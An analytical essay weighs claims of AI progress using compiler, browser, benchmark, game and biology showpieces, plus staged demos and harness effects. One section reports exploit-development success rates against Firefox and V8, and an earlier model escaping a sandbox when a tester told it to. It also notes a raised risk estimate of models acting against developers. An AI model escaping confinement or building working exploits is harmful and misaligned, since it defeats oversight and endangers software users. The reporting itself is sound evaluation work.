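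Carlini published a list of the compiler's faults. Even at its best, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations switched off. It uses GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because Claude's version of that code was about twice the permitted size. Its assembler and linker, two supporting programs, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration video. He tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because new features kept breaking old ones. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do.

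Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*, was generally impressed. He argued more broadly that AI now automates the writing of code, which makes design and judgement matter more. The project supports this view, since Carlini decided what to build and worked out how to tell whether it was correct. Carlini could also compare it with GCC, an existing compiler, whereas most new software has no finished equivalent to check against.

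### A browser of a million lines

A few weeks earlier, Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had set agents to build a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes several false starts. At first all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, much as Carlini's did, but they held on to their claims too long, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin then split them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue.

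This version ran for about a week with no human steering and wrote more than a million lines of code. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Willison (2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents were working at once at the peak. The agents in Lin's experiments used trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The browser could open Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly. Only days before, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029 (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026).

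Cursor's browser was incomplete. JavaScript, the language that makes most modern pages interactive, did not work, and one of the agents had switched it off while others were still building that part. The phrase "from scratch" also needs some qualification, because the agents had brought in outside code for jobs that arguably belonged to the project, including part of the page layout. Lin said that he had never told them how much to write themselves, that Cursor never meant people to use the browser, and that he was studying how to coordinate agents. Kapoor and colleagues call the browser "far from production-ready", and the million-line figure measures how much code the agents wrote but is weak evidence of its quality.

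METR (2026) describes a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Opus 4.6 made text-only copies of the card games *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro* that were mostly playable but somewhat broken. METR adds that work by AI models often looks good at first but worse on closer inspection, whereas first impressions of human work are more informative. This is a problem for showpieces because most viewers get only a first impression. It weakens the argument from the slope less, as long as people examine each model's work equally closely.

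### Limits that fell

Optimists can also point to tasks that models suddenly became able to do. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the harness that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats as the fair comparison between companies, and far more on another harness.

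ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, had also wrongly predicted that even when an AI solved a game, it would need many more moves than a person to find out how the game worked. It had measured how many moves people need by testing about 500 members of the public. On the more generous harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize openly reports that its hypothesis was mistaken. The result is unusually good evidence because ARC Prize had designed the test and written down what it expected.

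FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took a little longer. The best model solved about 5 per cent when Epoch launched it in July 2025, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but no correction explains a gap that large. Chen reports that models could barely win *Slay the Spire* months ago and now win more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting.

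Lists like this are selective, because people remember the limits that models overcame and rarely keep a list of those that remain. In the same game, for example, models are a long way from mastery. They reach at most 20 per cent at the hardest setting, and Fujiwara (2026), writing for the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, reports a study in which the newest models struggled badly in the later stages because they played too safely. Still, the list shows that "no model can do this today" has recently been a poor guide to the following year, at least on tests with clear scores.

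### Moving the goalposts

Many optimists complain that critics never count these successes. Once a machine can do something, people decide that the task never needed intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. A critic who changes the standard after every success can never be proved wrong, so their judgments give no information about how good AI is.

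The same book contains a good reply. Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and so able to do more than play chess. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. Chess had seemed a good test because people use planning and insight to play it, but Deep Blue won without general intelligence, mostly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. After that, it was right to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence.

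One way to tell a fair objection from an evasion is to check when people first raised it. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove that a system had general intelligence. When Astra got one, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone, but repeated this caveat and pointed out that the games are small and have fixed rules, unlike the world. A critic who raises the same objection only after the score comes out deserves less patience.

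Optimists also have a strong argument from the range of tasks AI can now do. Engineers built one machine to beat people at chess and a different one to beat them at Go. Astra solved both the puzzle games and the mathematics problems, and the same kind of model plays Pokémon and writes browsers. Each new success makes it harder to argue that the system found a trick peculiar to the test. A sceptic now has to propose a trick that works on all of these tasks, and as the range of tasks grows, such a trick becomes hard to distinguish from the ability itself.

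### What the case assumes

The optimists' conclusion depends on several assumptions that no single demonstration can establish, including that models will keep improving at the same rate. A chart of successive Claude models shows that they improved, but not why. If most of the improvement came from spending more on computing power, that rate will last only as long as companies can keep raising their spending.

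The case also depends on the tasks people show off resembling the tasks they don't. The showpieces had clear ways to check success. Carlini had GCC and large test suites, Lin's agents had the published standards for web browsers, and a game has a fairly obvious winner. Kapoor and colleagues warn that "whatever is precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for", so models may improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this has already happened. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. Naam still calls the real abilities impressive, but his evidence suggests slower progress on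 messy work. If he is right, "soon" could mean several more years.

Finally, the case assumes that once an AI has done something, it will fairly soon do it dependably. Carlini's compiler is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could write a compiler, but he ran the full project once, with an expert watching for two weeks and adding tests when things went wrong. Kapoor and several colleagues had found earlier that agents' average accuracy was rising fast while their reliability improved much more slowly.

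## The sceptics' case: a chosen success in a narrow setting shows little

A sceptic can accept that Carlini's compiler works and that Claude finished *Pokémon Red*, and still deny that either result shows much about how far AI has come. The argument has four parts. Companies choose what to show, and they make money when people are impressed. An early success may not lead to anything bigger. Viewers assume that a machine has the abilities a person would need to do the same thing. And machines that do astonishing things also fail at things children can do, which suggests that they lack something basic.

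### The seller picks the sample

The 2026 post *Against Credulous AI Hype* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously. It argues that readers should treat a company's account of its model as advertising, because each new model costs billions of dollars and may bring in billions more from investors. Advertising can be true, but the advertiser picks the task, the comparison and the runs that people hear about.

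Outsiders often can't repeat the test. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at breaking into software. Two months later, it released a similar model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this makes Fable 5 no more useful than Opus 4.8 for such work. This arrangement has good safety reasons behind it, but it prevents the public from checking the company's most striking claims.

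According to the post, Anthropic may have held Mythos Preview back because it wasn't ready, and used the delay to build excitement before selling shares. One commenter replied that companies rarely advertise a product by calling it dangerous, or publish long lists of their own mistakes. Another answered that OpenAI had once called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that this was marketing too. Outsiders can't easily determine the motive, and a company can profit from a true claim. The release of Fable 5 makes the suspicion a little less likely, although two months may be long enough to finish a model.

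### A monkey up a tree

In 1958, the US Navy demonstrated Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network. According to the *New York Times*, the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problems. Within a few years, British and American funders had sharply cut their support for AI, in what researchers call the first AI winter.

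The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, retells this history and argues that people keep making the same mistake, which Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early critic of machine translation, named the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is the belief that all work on machine intelligence follows a single path to true AI, so even a trivial improvement is a step forward. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

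A monkey climbing a tree does get closer to the moon, and a chart of its height would show steady improvement. But the chart wouldn't show where the tree ends, and reaching the moon takes a rocket, however well the monkey climbs. A chart of successive Claude models playing Pokémon has the same limitation, because it doesn't show whether the method that produced them could also produce, say, a good scientist.

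Mitchell lists three systems that people hailed as steps of this kind: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. With hindsight, the description fits GPT-3 better than Deep Blue, whose chips were specialised for chess. GPT-3 was an early version of the technology behind today's models. The perceptron also turned out to be a first step, though the Navy's predictions for it took more than half a century to come even partly true. Those hopes looked foolish by 1969, but the perceptron was a forerunner of today's neural networks, which can in some sense see, talk and write.

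Pointing out the first-step fallacy shows that anyone who claims to know where a particular step leads needs other evidence, but it doesn't show that the step leads nowhere.

### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, warns about a related mistake in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). He returned to it in a 2017 essay on the "seven deadly sins" of predicting the future of AI.

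People constantly use one performance to judge what else somebody can do. If a programmer writes a C compiler, her colleagues can safely assume that she can also find her way around a building. According to Brooks, people make the same kind of inference when they hear that a robot or an AI system has performed some task, and their estimate of its competence is usually "wildly overinflated". The inference works for people because human abilities tend to occur together, but there is much less reason to expect this of machines. Opus 4.6, for example, wrote Carlini's compiler but also spent months on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road.

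Misleading names make the mistake easier. Mitchell takes the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell sees the same problem in benchmarks. After programs outscored people on tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", one headline said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Many of these tests contain statistical patterns that let a program find the right answer without having the skill the test is named after.

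Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks denying that AI is about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists or the world's truck drivers. These claims are about whole occupations, so a compiler built under two weeks of expert supervision does not refute them.

His warning has less force when a model is good at something its developers did not train it for. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as a general-purpose model without specific training for cybersecurity, and thinks its skill in that field probably reflects general improvement. If so, a good result on a hacking test is evidence of broader progress, although outsiders have no evidence about the training beyond the company's own statement.

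### Failing where children succeed

Mitchell quotes Minsky's remark that "easy things are hard". Looking around, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement have been harder for machines than chess. She also cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that some games are easy for people but much harder for machines than Go. His example was charades, which takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. In 2021, Mitchell considered these abilities far beyond any AI. Like Dreyfus, she thinks machines fall short because they lack common sense, the background knowledge of everyday life that people use without noticing.

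This part of the case fits poorly with Brooks's warning. If a machine's abilities don't come in the same bundles as a person's, viewers can infer little about its other abilities from its success at something hard or its failure at something easy. Sceptics who reject the human pattern when interpreting successes can't consistently rely on it to interpret failures.

Sceptics can reply that general intelligence, by definition, includes the easy things, so a machine that can't do them doesn't have it. That is correct, but only about the machine as it is now. Much of what Bradshaw found missing in early Claude, for instance, came with later versions.

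### A Firefox test and a figure that fell from 72 to 4

*Against Credulous AI Hype* applies the sceptics' case to one widely repeated number. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview "in a different league" from Opus 4.6 at developing exploits, which are working attacks that use a bug. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Opus 4.6 could turn a bug it had found in the browser Firefox into something really harmful 1 per cent of the time, and that Mythos could do so 72 per cent of the time. The post calls this "selective and misleading".

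Anthropic describes the test in the system card it published with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had found bugs in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Anthropic then gave several models 50 groups of crashes from the old version and asked them to develop an exploit that could copy a secret. Each model had five attempts per group, or 250 in all. The target was the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the sandbox that normally confines it or other layers of defence. Wiblin's 72 per cent is therefore Mythos's success rate against that part alone, not against Firefox as people use it.

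Almost every success relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic reran the test without them, the rate of complete success fell to 4.4 per cent. The percentages come from *Firefox 147*, a web page about the test that transcribes the card's charts. "Any success" includes attempts that gained only partial control.

| Model | Complete success, all bugs | Any success, all bugs | Complete success, two bugs removed | Any success, two bugs removed |
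|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

The post's figures are right, but it leaves out most of this table. Without the two bugs, Mythos Preview still made at least partial progress in 85 per cent of attempts, and its lead over Opus 4.6 on that measure grew. The two bugs mattered because they were the easiest to exploit. The post stresses that they have "since been fixed", but Mozilla had fixed every bug in the test.

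Which percentage is the better guide depends on what an attacker has to work with. An attacker needs only one usable bug, and picking it out was part of the task, so 72 per cent is a fair measure of what the model could do with that collection. An attacker who has only less promising bugs would do better to look at the 4.4 per cent. (Removing bugs also changes how a model spends its time. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two, and Anthropic's guess is that it had been wasting its effort on them.)

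Neither percentage covers other software. The best evidence on that came in May 2026, after the post, when *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's results on two new benchmarks that academic researchers developed. One uses 41 fixed bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with defences switched on. Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control at least once with 21 of the bugs, and no other model in the same harness did so with any. The other covers 898 bugs in many kinds of software, with defences off. Mythos succeeded with the intended bug on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran its own models, but the academics behind the V8 benchmark checked the results.

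The model's advance clearly didn't depend on two lucky bugs. But 157 out of 898 is about 17 per cent, so anyone who took 72 per cent as a general success rate would have been badly wrong.

The Firefox test now looks easy for newer models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had produced complete exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98 per cent. Sceptics have good reason to ask for results without the two bugs. Anthropic's June and September cards don't include them for Firefox, so readers can't tell how much the newer scores depend on those bugs.

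The post also criticises Wiblin for inferring that the model could probably break out of any software confinement. The April system card contained better evidence for this criticism than the post used. In one outside test, Mythos Preview failed to find any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. But an earlier version had escaped from a different sandbox when a tester told it to try. Wiblin's worry looks less far-fetched now than it did in April. In August, after incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from its models acting against their developers' wishes to "low", from "very low" in June.

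### One standard for both sides

A commenter complained that the post applied "more rigour to the bullish case than the bearish one". The commenter's main example was the post's claim that an "independent analysis" had found many of the same vulnerabilities with much smaller models. The analysis came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding bugs and benefits if people believe that harnesses matter more than models. AISLE had also shown the models selected pieces of code, which is much easier than searching a whole program, and it did not report a false-alarm rate.

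The commenter was right. The post's own objections in Anthropic's case are to a commercial interest, an easy version of the task and a missing figure, and leaving out the 85 per cent was a similar lapse.

Later evidence supported the post's conclusion more than it supported the post's source. According to further comments, both systems examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data. AISLE's system found five vulnerabilities that received entries in the public catalogue, known as CVEs, while Mythos found one. Mythos went second, when there was less left to find, but AISLE's founder, who declared his interest, says his system then searched again and found six that Mythos had missed. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had.

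The internet company Cloudflare tried Mythos and other leading models in the same harness. The others found a fair number of the same bugs but, unlike Mythos, could not combine them into a working attack. The post seems to have been roughly right that cheaper models in a good harness can find bugs. But the Firefox test was a poor target for the post, because it measured exploitation, where Mythos had improved most.

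Both sides can also cite figures from Mozilla. It patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after using an early version of Mythos Preview to examine the code. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) called this result important data for the debate over hype. But Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the official list of fixes credits Claude with only three individual CVEs. The two counts may both be correct, since a single entry can cover several bugs.

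The post is more convincing on benchmarks. It cites an analysis in which models outscored people on questions about X-rays without seeing the X-rays, and another in which researchers scored 100 per cent on several major benchmarks without solving any of the tasks. It also notes that Opus 4.7 did worse than earlier models on a test of finding information in long texts full of distractions. Anthropic replied that it was phasing the test out because people don't use long texts that way. According to the post, this suggests that the company cares more about typical use than about general ability. Even if so, that is a sensible priority for a company with customers. The commenter also asked how anybody would measure "genuine intelligence" instead.

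### Marcus and LeCun after GPT-6 Astra

Gary Marcus is probably the best-known sceptic of language models. After GPT-5 fell short of expectations, he declared in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (2025) that belief in imminent superintelligence was collapsing. That belief recovered quickly. On 6 September 2026, days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI [artificial general intelligence] has arrived".

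Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. But in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus's first reaction, that Astra itself looked "pretty impressive" and that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance.

Marcus also claimed vindication. For nearly a decade, he has argued that AI needs symbolic world models, explicit descriptions of how things work that a program can reason with. ARC Prize observed Astra doing something like this in its puzzle games, where it represented the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. This supports his view of what good performance requires. But he has usually argued for systems in which engineers combine neural networks with symbolic methods. If Astra learned to write such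 rules through ordinary training, the result is evidence against the need for engineers to build them in.

Some of Gary Marcus's earlier claims have held up poorly. In 2022, he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", but benchmark scores from the following four years show little sign that progress stalled.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still holds that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine must learn how the physical world works, and that text contains too little of that knowledge. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he doubted that a model of any size could learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Models now answer such questions easily. That counts against his view of what text can teach, but his wider claim may still be right, since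 describing what happens to an object on a table is much easier than clearing the table.

Forrester, a research firm, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped write a definition of AGI and then shifted to ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence. Marcus made a public bet about ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of 2024. If Forrester means that list, Marcus's requirements were very demanding, but he set them well before Astra came out.

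### What a sceptic takes for granted

Critics learned of the 4.4 per cent figure from a document Anthropic itself published. There is more reason to distrust a company when it can hide unwelcome results, either because it has stopped reporting a figure or because nobody outside can run the test.

Sceptics also assume that the showpieces come from a narrow range of tasks. This is no longer true in the way it was when one machine played chess and another played Go, but METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 before its release support a weaker version of the claim. According to Anthropic's September card, METR found the model especially strong on tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of feedback, and below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. This suggests that the range of subjects is wide, but the best results still come from work that is easy to check.

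Sceptics who say that AI lacks something basic must also argue that gradual improvement won't supply it. The commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* notes that prominent researchers have confidently announced fundamental limits since language models first appeared, and that their track record isn't great. Confident optimists have been wrong too. In 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

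Finally, sceptics need to be able to name a result that would change their minds. The commenter could not tell what would persuade the post's author that the excitement was reasonable. Marcus's ten requirements may be too demanding, but other people can at least check whether they are met.

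## How much of the result is the model's own work

Few impressive results come from a model alone. People pick the task, write the software around the model (the harness) and prepare the data, which can include earlier human work. Sometimes they also edit the film or secretly operate the system, and sometimes the model saw the answers in training. Sceptics often suspect that this help produced most of the result, while optimists tend to see it as a convenience that the next model will not need. Editing and hidden operators mislead an audience about what happened. Harnesses, prepared data and training are ordinary parts of using AI, so their share of the result is harder to judge.

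### Edited footage and hidden operators

Google launched Gemini on 6 December 2023 with a six-minute video. In it, someone draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures, and a voice comments within moments, as if Gemini were watching. When the person makes the shapes for rock, paper and scissors, the voice names the game. Google later confirmed to Bloomberg that it had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. Its developer blog showed the prompt for the hand game, which included all three gestures and a hint that this was a game. In the caption under the video, Google disclosed only that it had cut delays and shortened answers.

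Gemini recognised the gestures, but a person had picked out the moments that mattered and told the model what kind of answer to look for. Most viewers would have assumed the model did both itself.

Benchmark tables can mislead in a similar way. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing results for Llama 4 from an internal build rather than the version it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the company had fudged the results.

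Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots poured drinks, chatted and played games with guests at a company event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024. Bloomberg reported within days that Tesla employees had controlled much of this remotely, although the robots apparently walked by themselves. When a guest asked, one of the robots replied that a human was assisting it that day. The event was fair evidence that the robots' hands and motors could do a bartender's work when a person made the decisions, but it showed very little about the robots' intelligence.

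### One model in two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. OpenAI announced the higher score in its launch post.

The harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. With the adapter, Astra's score hardly depended on how much it reasoned before each move. At the "low" reasoning setting, it scored 98 per cent with the adapter and 17.5 per cent in the Standard harness. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about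 $19,000 against $26,000 in the Standard harness.

OpenAI had raised the problem in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. Sol then scored 38.3 per cent on the public set of games, up from 13.3, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

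Neither setting gave Astra any maps, rules or hints about the games, so the ideas behind the extra 37 points were still its own. Telling a model where to find a key is a very different kind of help. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such tools. That makes sense when comparing Astra with people, but in a comparison with other models, the programs should count as Astra's work because Astra wrote them.

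Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. Many people contrasted Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. The Next Web also printed the original comparison and later corrected it.

### The enzyme that two groups found

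On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system involving reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a huge DNA database, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, and reported it to the scientists. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues present this in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* as evidence that language models can start biological discoveries on their own.

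People had supplied a good deal before the search began. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes and gave the agents five examples. Generations of biologists had collected and catalogued the sequences. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme. The company claimed to have discovered only the repeats beside it and what they might mean, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

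Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. He had come across the enzymes in 2022, and the group had noticed the repeats more than a year before the announcement. They had not published their findings, but they had regularly used Claude for the past three years. Mestre had shown it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system. The group had also analysed data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later used. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told reporters that "many of us know about these systems".

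Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre says he can't show that the company took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. In an interview reported in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he said that the agents had a narrow biological problem to solve and worked on a dataset that experts had already computed. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* argues more generally that agents need well-organised biological data, because mixing up two versions of a genome can ruin an analysis.

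The system was probably not new to specialists, although Anthropic may well be right that nobody had published a description of it. There is no public evidence that Mestre's files reached the model, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's denial. The most important question for judging the model is whether the agent noticed the pattern itself, and Anthropic has the better evidence on that. Yoon and colleagues examined the agents' transcripts, which showed Claude reading the raw DNA and remarking on the repeats. They also traced this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. Something in the instructions could still have sent the agent to the right place. The scientists did not describe their exact prompts, and publishing them would help settle Mestre's point about direction.

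If the agent did find the pattern without a hint, Anthropic loses some glory because it can't claim to be first, but this takes little away from Claude's ability. Finding in a day what a specialist group had also found is impressive. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the model a smaller role. He told CNN that such agents are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. His description seems right, but so does that of Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who saw "a real shift" in the agents' having to judge for themselves what was interesting.

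The argument resumed in November over vaults, hollow protein particles in animal and plant cells whose purpose nobody knows. Anthropic's scientists used Claude to search 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the main vault protein, then put 44 candidate genes into bacteria. Seven of the resulting proteins formed vault-like particles. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently joined the project as an adviser, said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's huge resources, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). Mestre had also been working on vaults in bacteria and viruses, again with Claude's help, and called the overlap suspicious. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied his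 work had influenced the analysis.

### Answers in the training data

Part of Mestre's complaint is a suspicion of contamination, meaning that a task's answers were in the model's training data. A contaminated model can give the right answer without being able to work it out. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually have to detect contamination indirectly, by writing new questions of the same kind and checking whether the model scores lower on them.

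In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that had been online since 2021. They wrote about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty and tested many models on both sets. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The better a model could predict the wording of the old problems, the more its score tended to drop, which suggests partial memorisation. The best models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Contamination therefore had a measurable effect, but it explained only a small part of the high scores.

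A model may also have the answers at hand during the test. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* describes a project in which Claude designed proteins that stick to chosen targets, some of which had been used in public design contests. In four of six contests, Claude could see the human entries but was told not to use them. Claude had a better hit rate than the contestants for most of the targets. Nobody has shown that it copied, but a comparison on new targets would be more convincing.

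A game like *Pokémon*, where models mostly remember the plot, is less clear-cut. Karten and colleagues argue that turning such knowledge into thousands of sensible actions is a different task from recalling it, so memorised facts should inflate results less than they do in a quiz. A game released after the model's training ended is still a cleaner test. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*.

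### Jev's run of *Pokémon Red*

In September 2026, Andrew Boyd, founder of Standard Agents, announced that a model called Jev had finished *Pokémon Red* in less than a week. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, contrasted this with the chatbots that had "stalled for months". Jev is a decision model from the company TypeSafe. It receives a list of options with some facts about each, picks the one that seems most likely to be best, and reports how confident it is. It doesn't write text or look at images.

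To play the game, Jev needed somebody to write the lists. TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5* explains that Boyd's software turned the state of the game into options and facts. Claude Opus 5, a language model, read the game's log and changed the options or facts when Jev got stuck. It followed TypeSafe's advice to cut the text Jev received by about two thirds, and it replaced numbers with words. The software also slowed from about one decision a second to one every six seconds, to make Jev less likely to repeat itself. Viewers could make suggestions in a chat, and the useful ones were added to the options.

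The software's changelog had 474 entries, and nearly all of them recorded a mistake and its fix. If all the entries date from the week of the run, they averaged almost three an hour. Jev tried 53 times to walk through a closed entrance at the Elite Four, and it used the same ladder in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes.

The table compares the division of labour with that in Hu's partial run of *FireRed*, where Claude Fable 5 had a very thin harness. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes Hu's run.

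| Job | Jev in Boyd's run | Fable 5 in Hu's run |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Boyd's software | the model, from screenshots |
| Memory | the software's log, and the facts that the software passed on | the model's own notes and summaries |
| Route-finding | shared: the software offered moves and Jev chose | the model |
| Goals | largely whoever wrote the options: Boyd, Opus 5 and some viewers | the model, partly from what it remembered of the game |
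| Correction of mistakes | Opus 5, with tips from viewers | the model |
| Choice of the next action | Jev, from a list | the model, from the buttons |
| Result | finished the game | one badge of eight, then stopped |

Jev's result was far better, but Fable 5 did nearly every job itself, while Jev fully did only one. A language model diagnosed the problems and rewrote the choices, so it is also misleading to call this a victory for a new kind of AI over language models.

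In a separate project, Christian Mathiesen of the company Frigade first had Jev choose the buttons itself, and it never left Pallet Town, where the game begins. He then had software read the game's memory and list the permitted actions, so that Jev only had to choose among them. Jev's failure with buttons suggests that the lists in Boyd's run accounted for much of the result. Jev's choices may still have contributed, since TypeSafe built the model to choose between described options, and buttons carry almost no description.

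A poker test also gives some reason to doubt those choices. In *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, backnotprop (2026) had a program work out the correct play for one situation and then asked Jev what to do. Jev held a straight, and backnotprop told it the opponent's exact cards, which made a flush, the better hand. Jev answered that it was ahead and bet everything it had, five times out of five. The program had done all the arithmetic in advance, so Jev only had to compare two hands. Still, five repeats of one hand are little more than one test, and a model that is bad at poker can still be good at picking a door.

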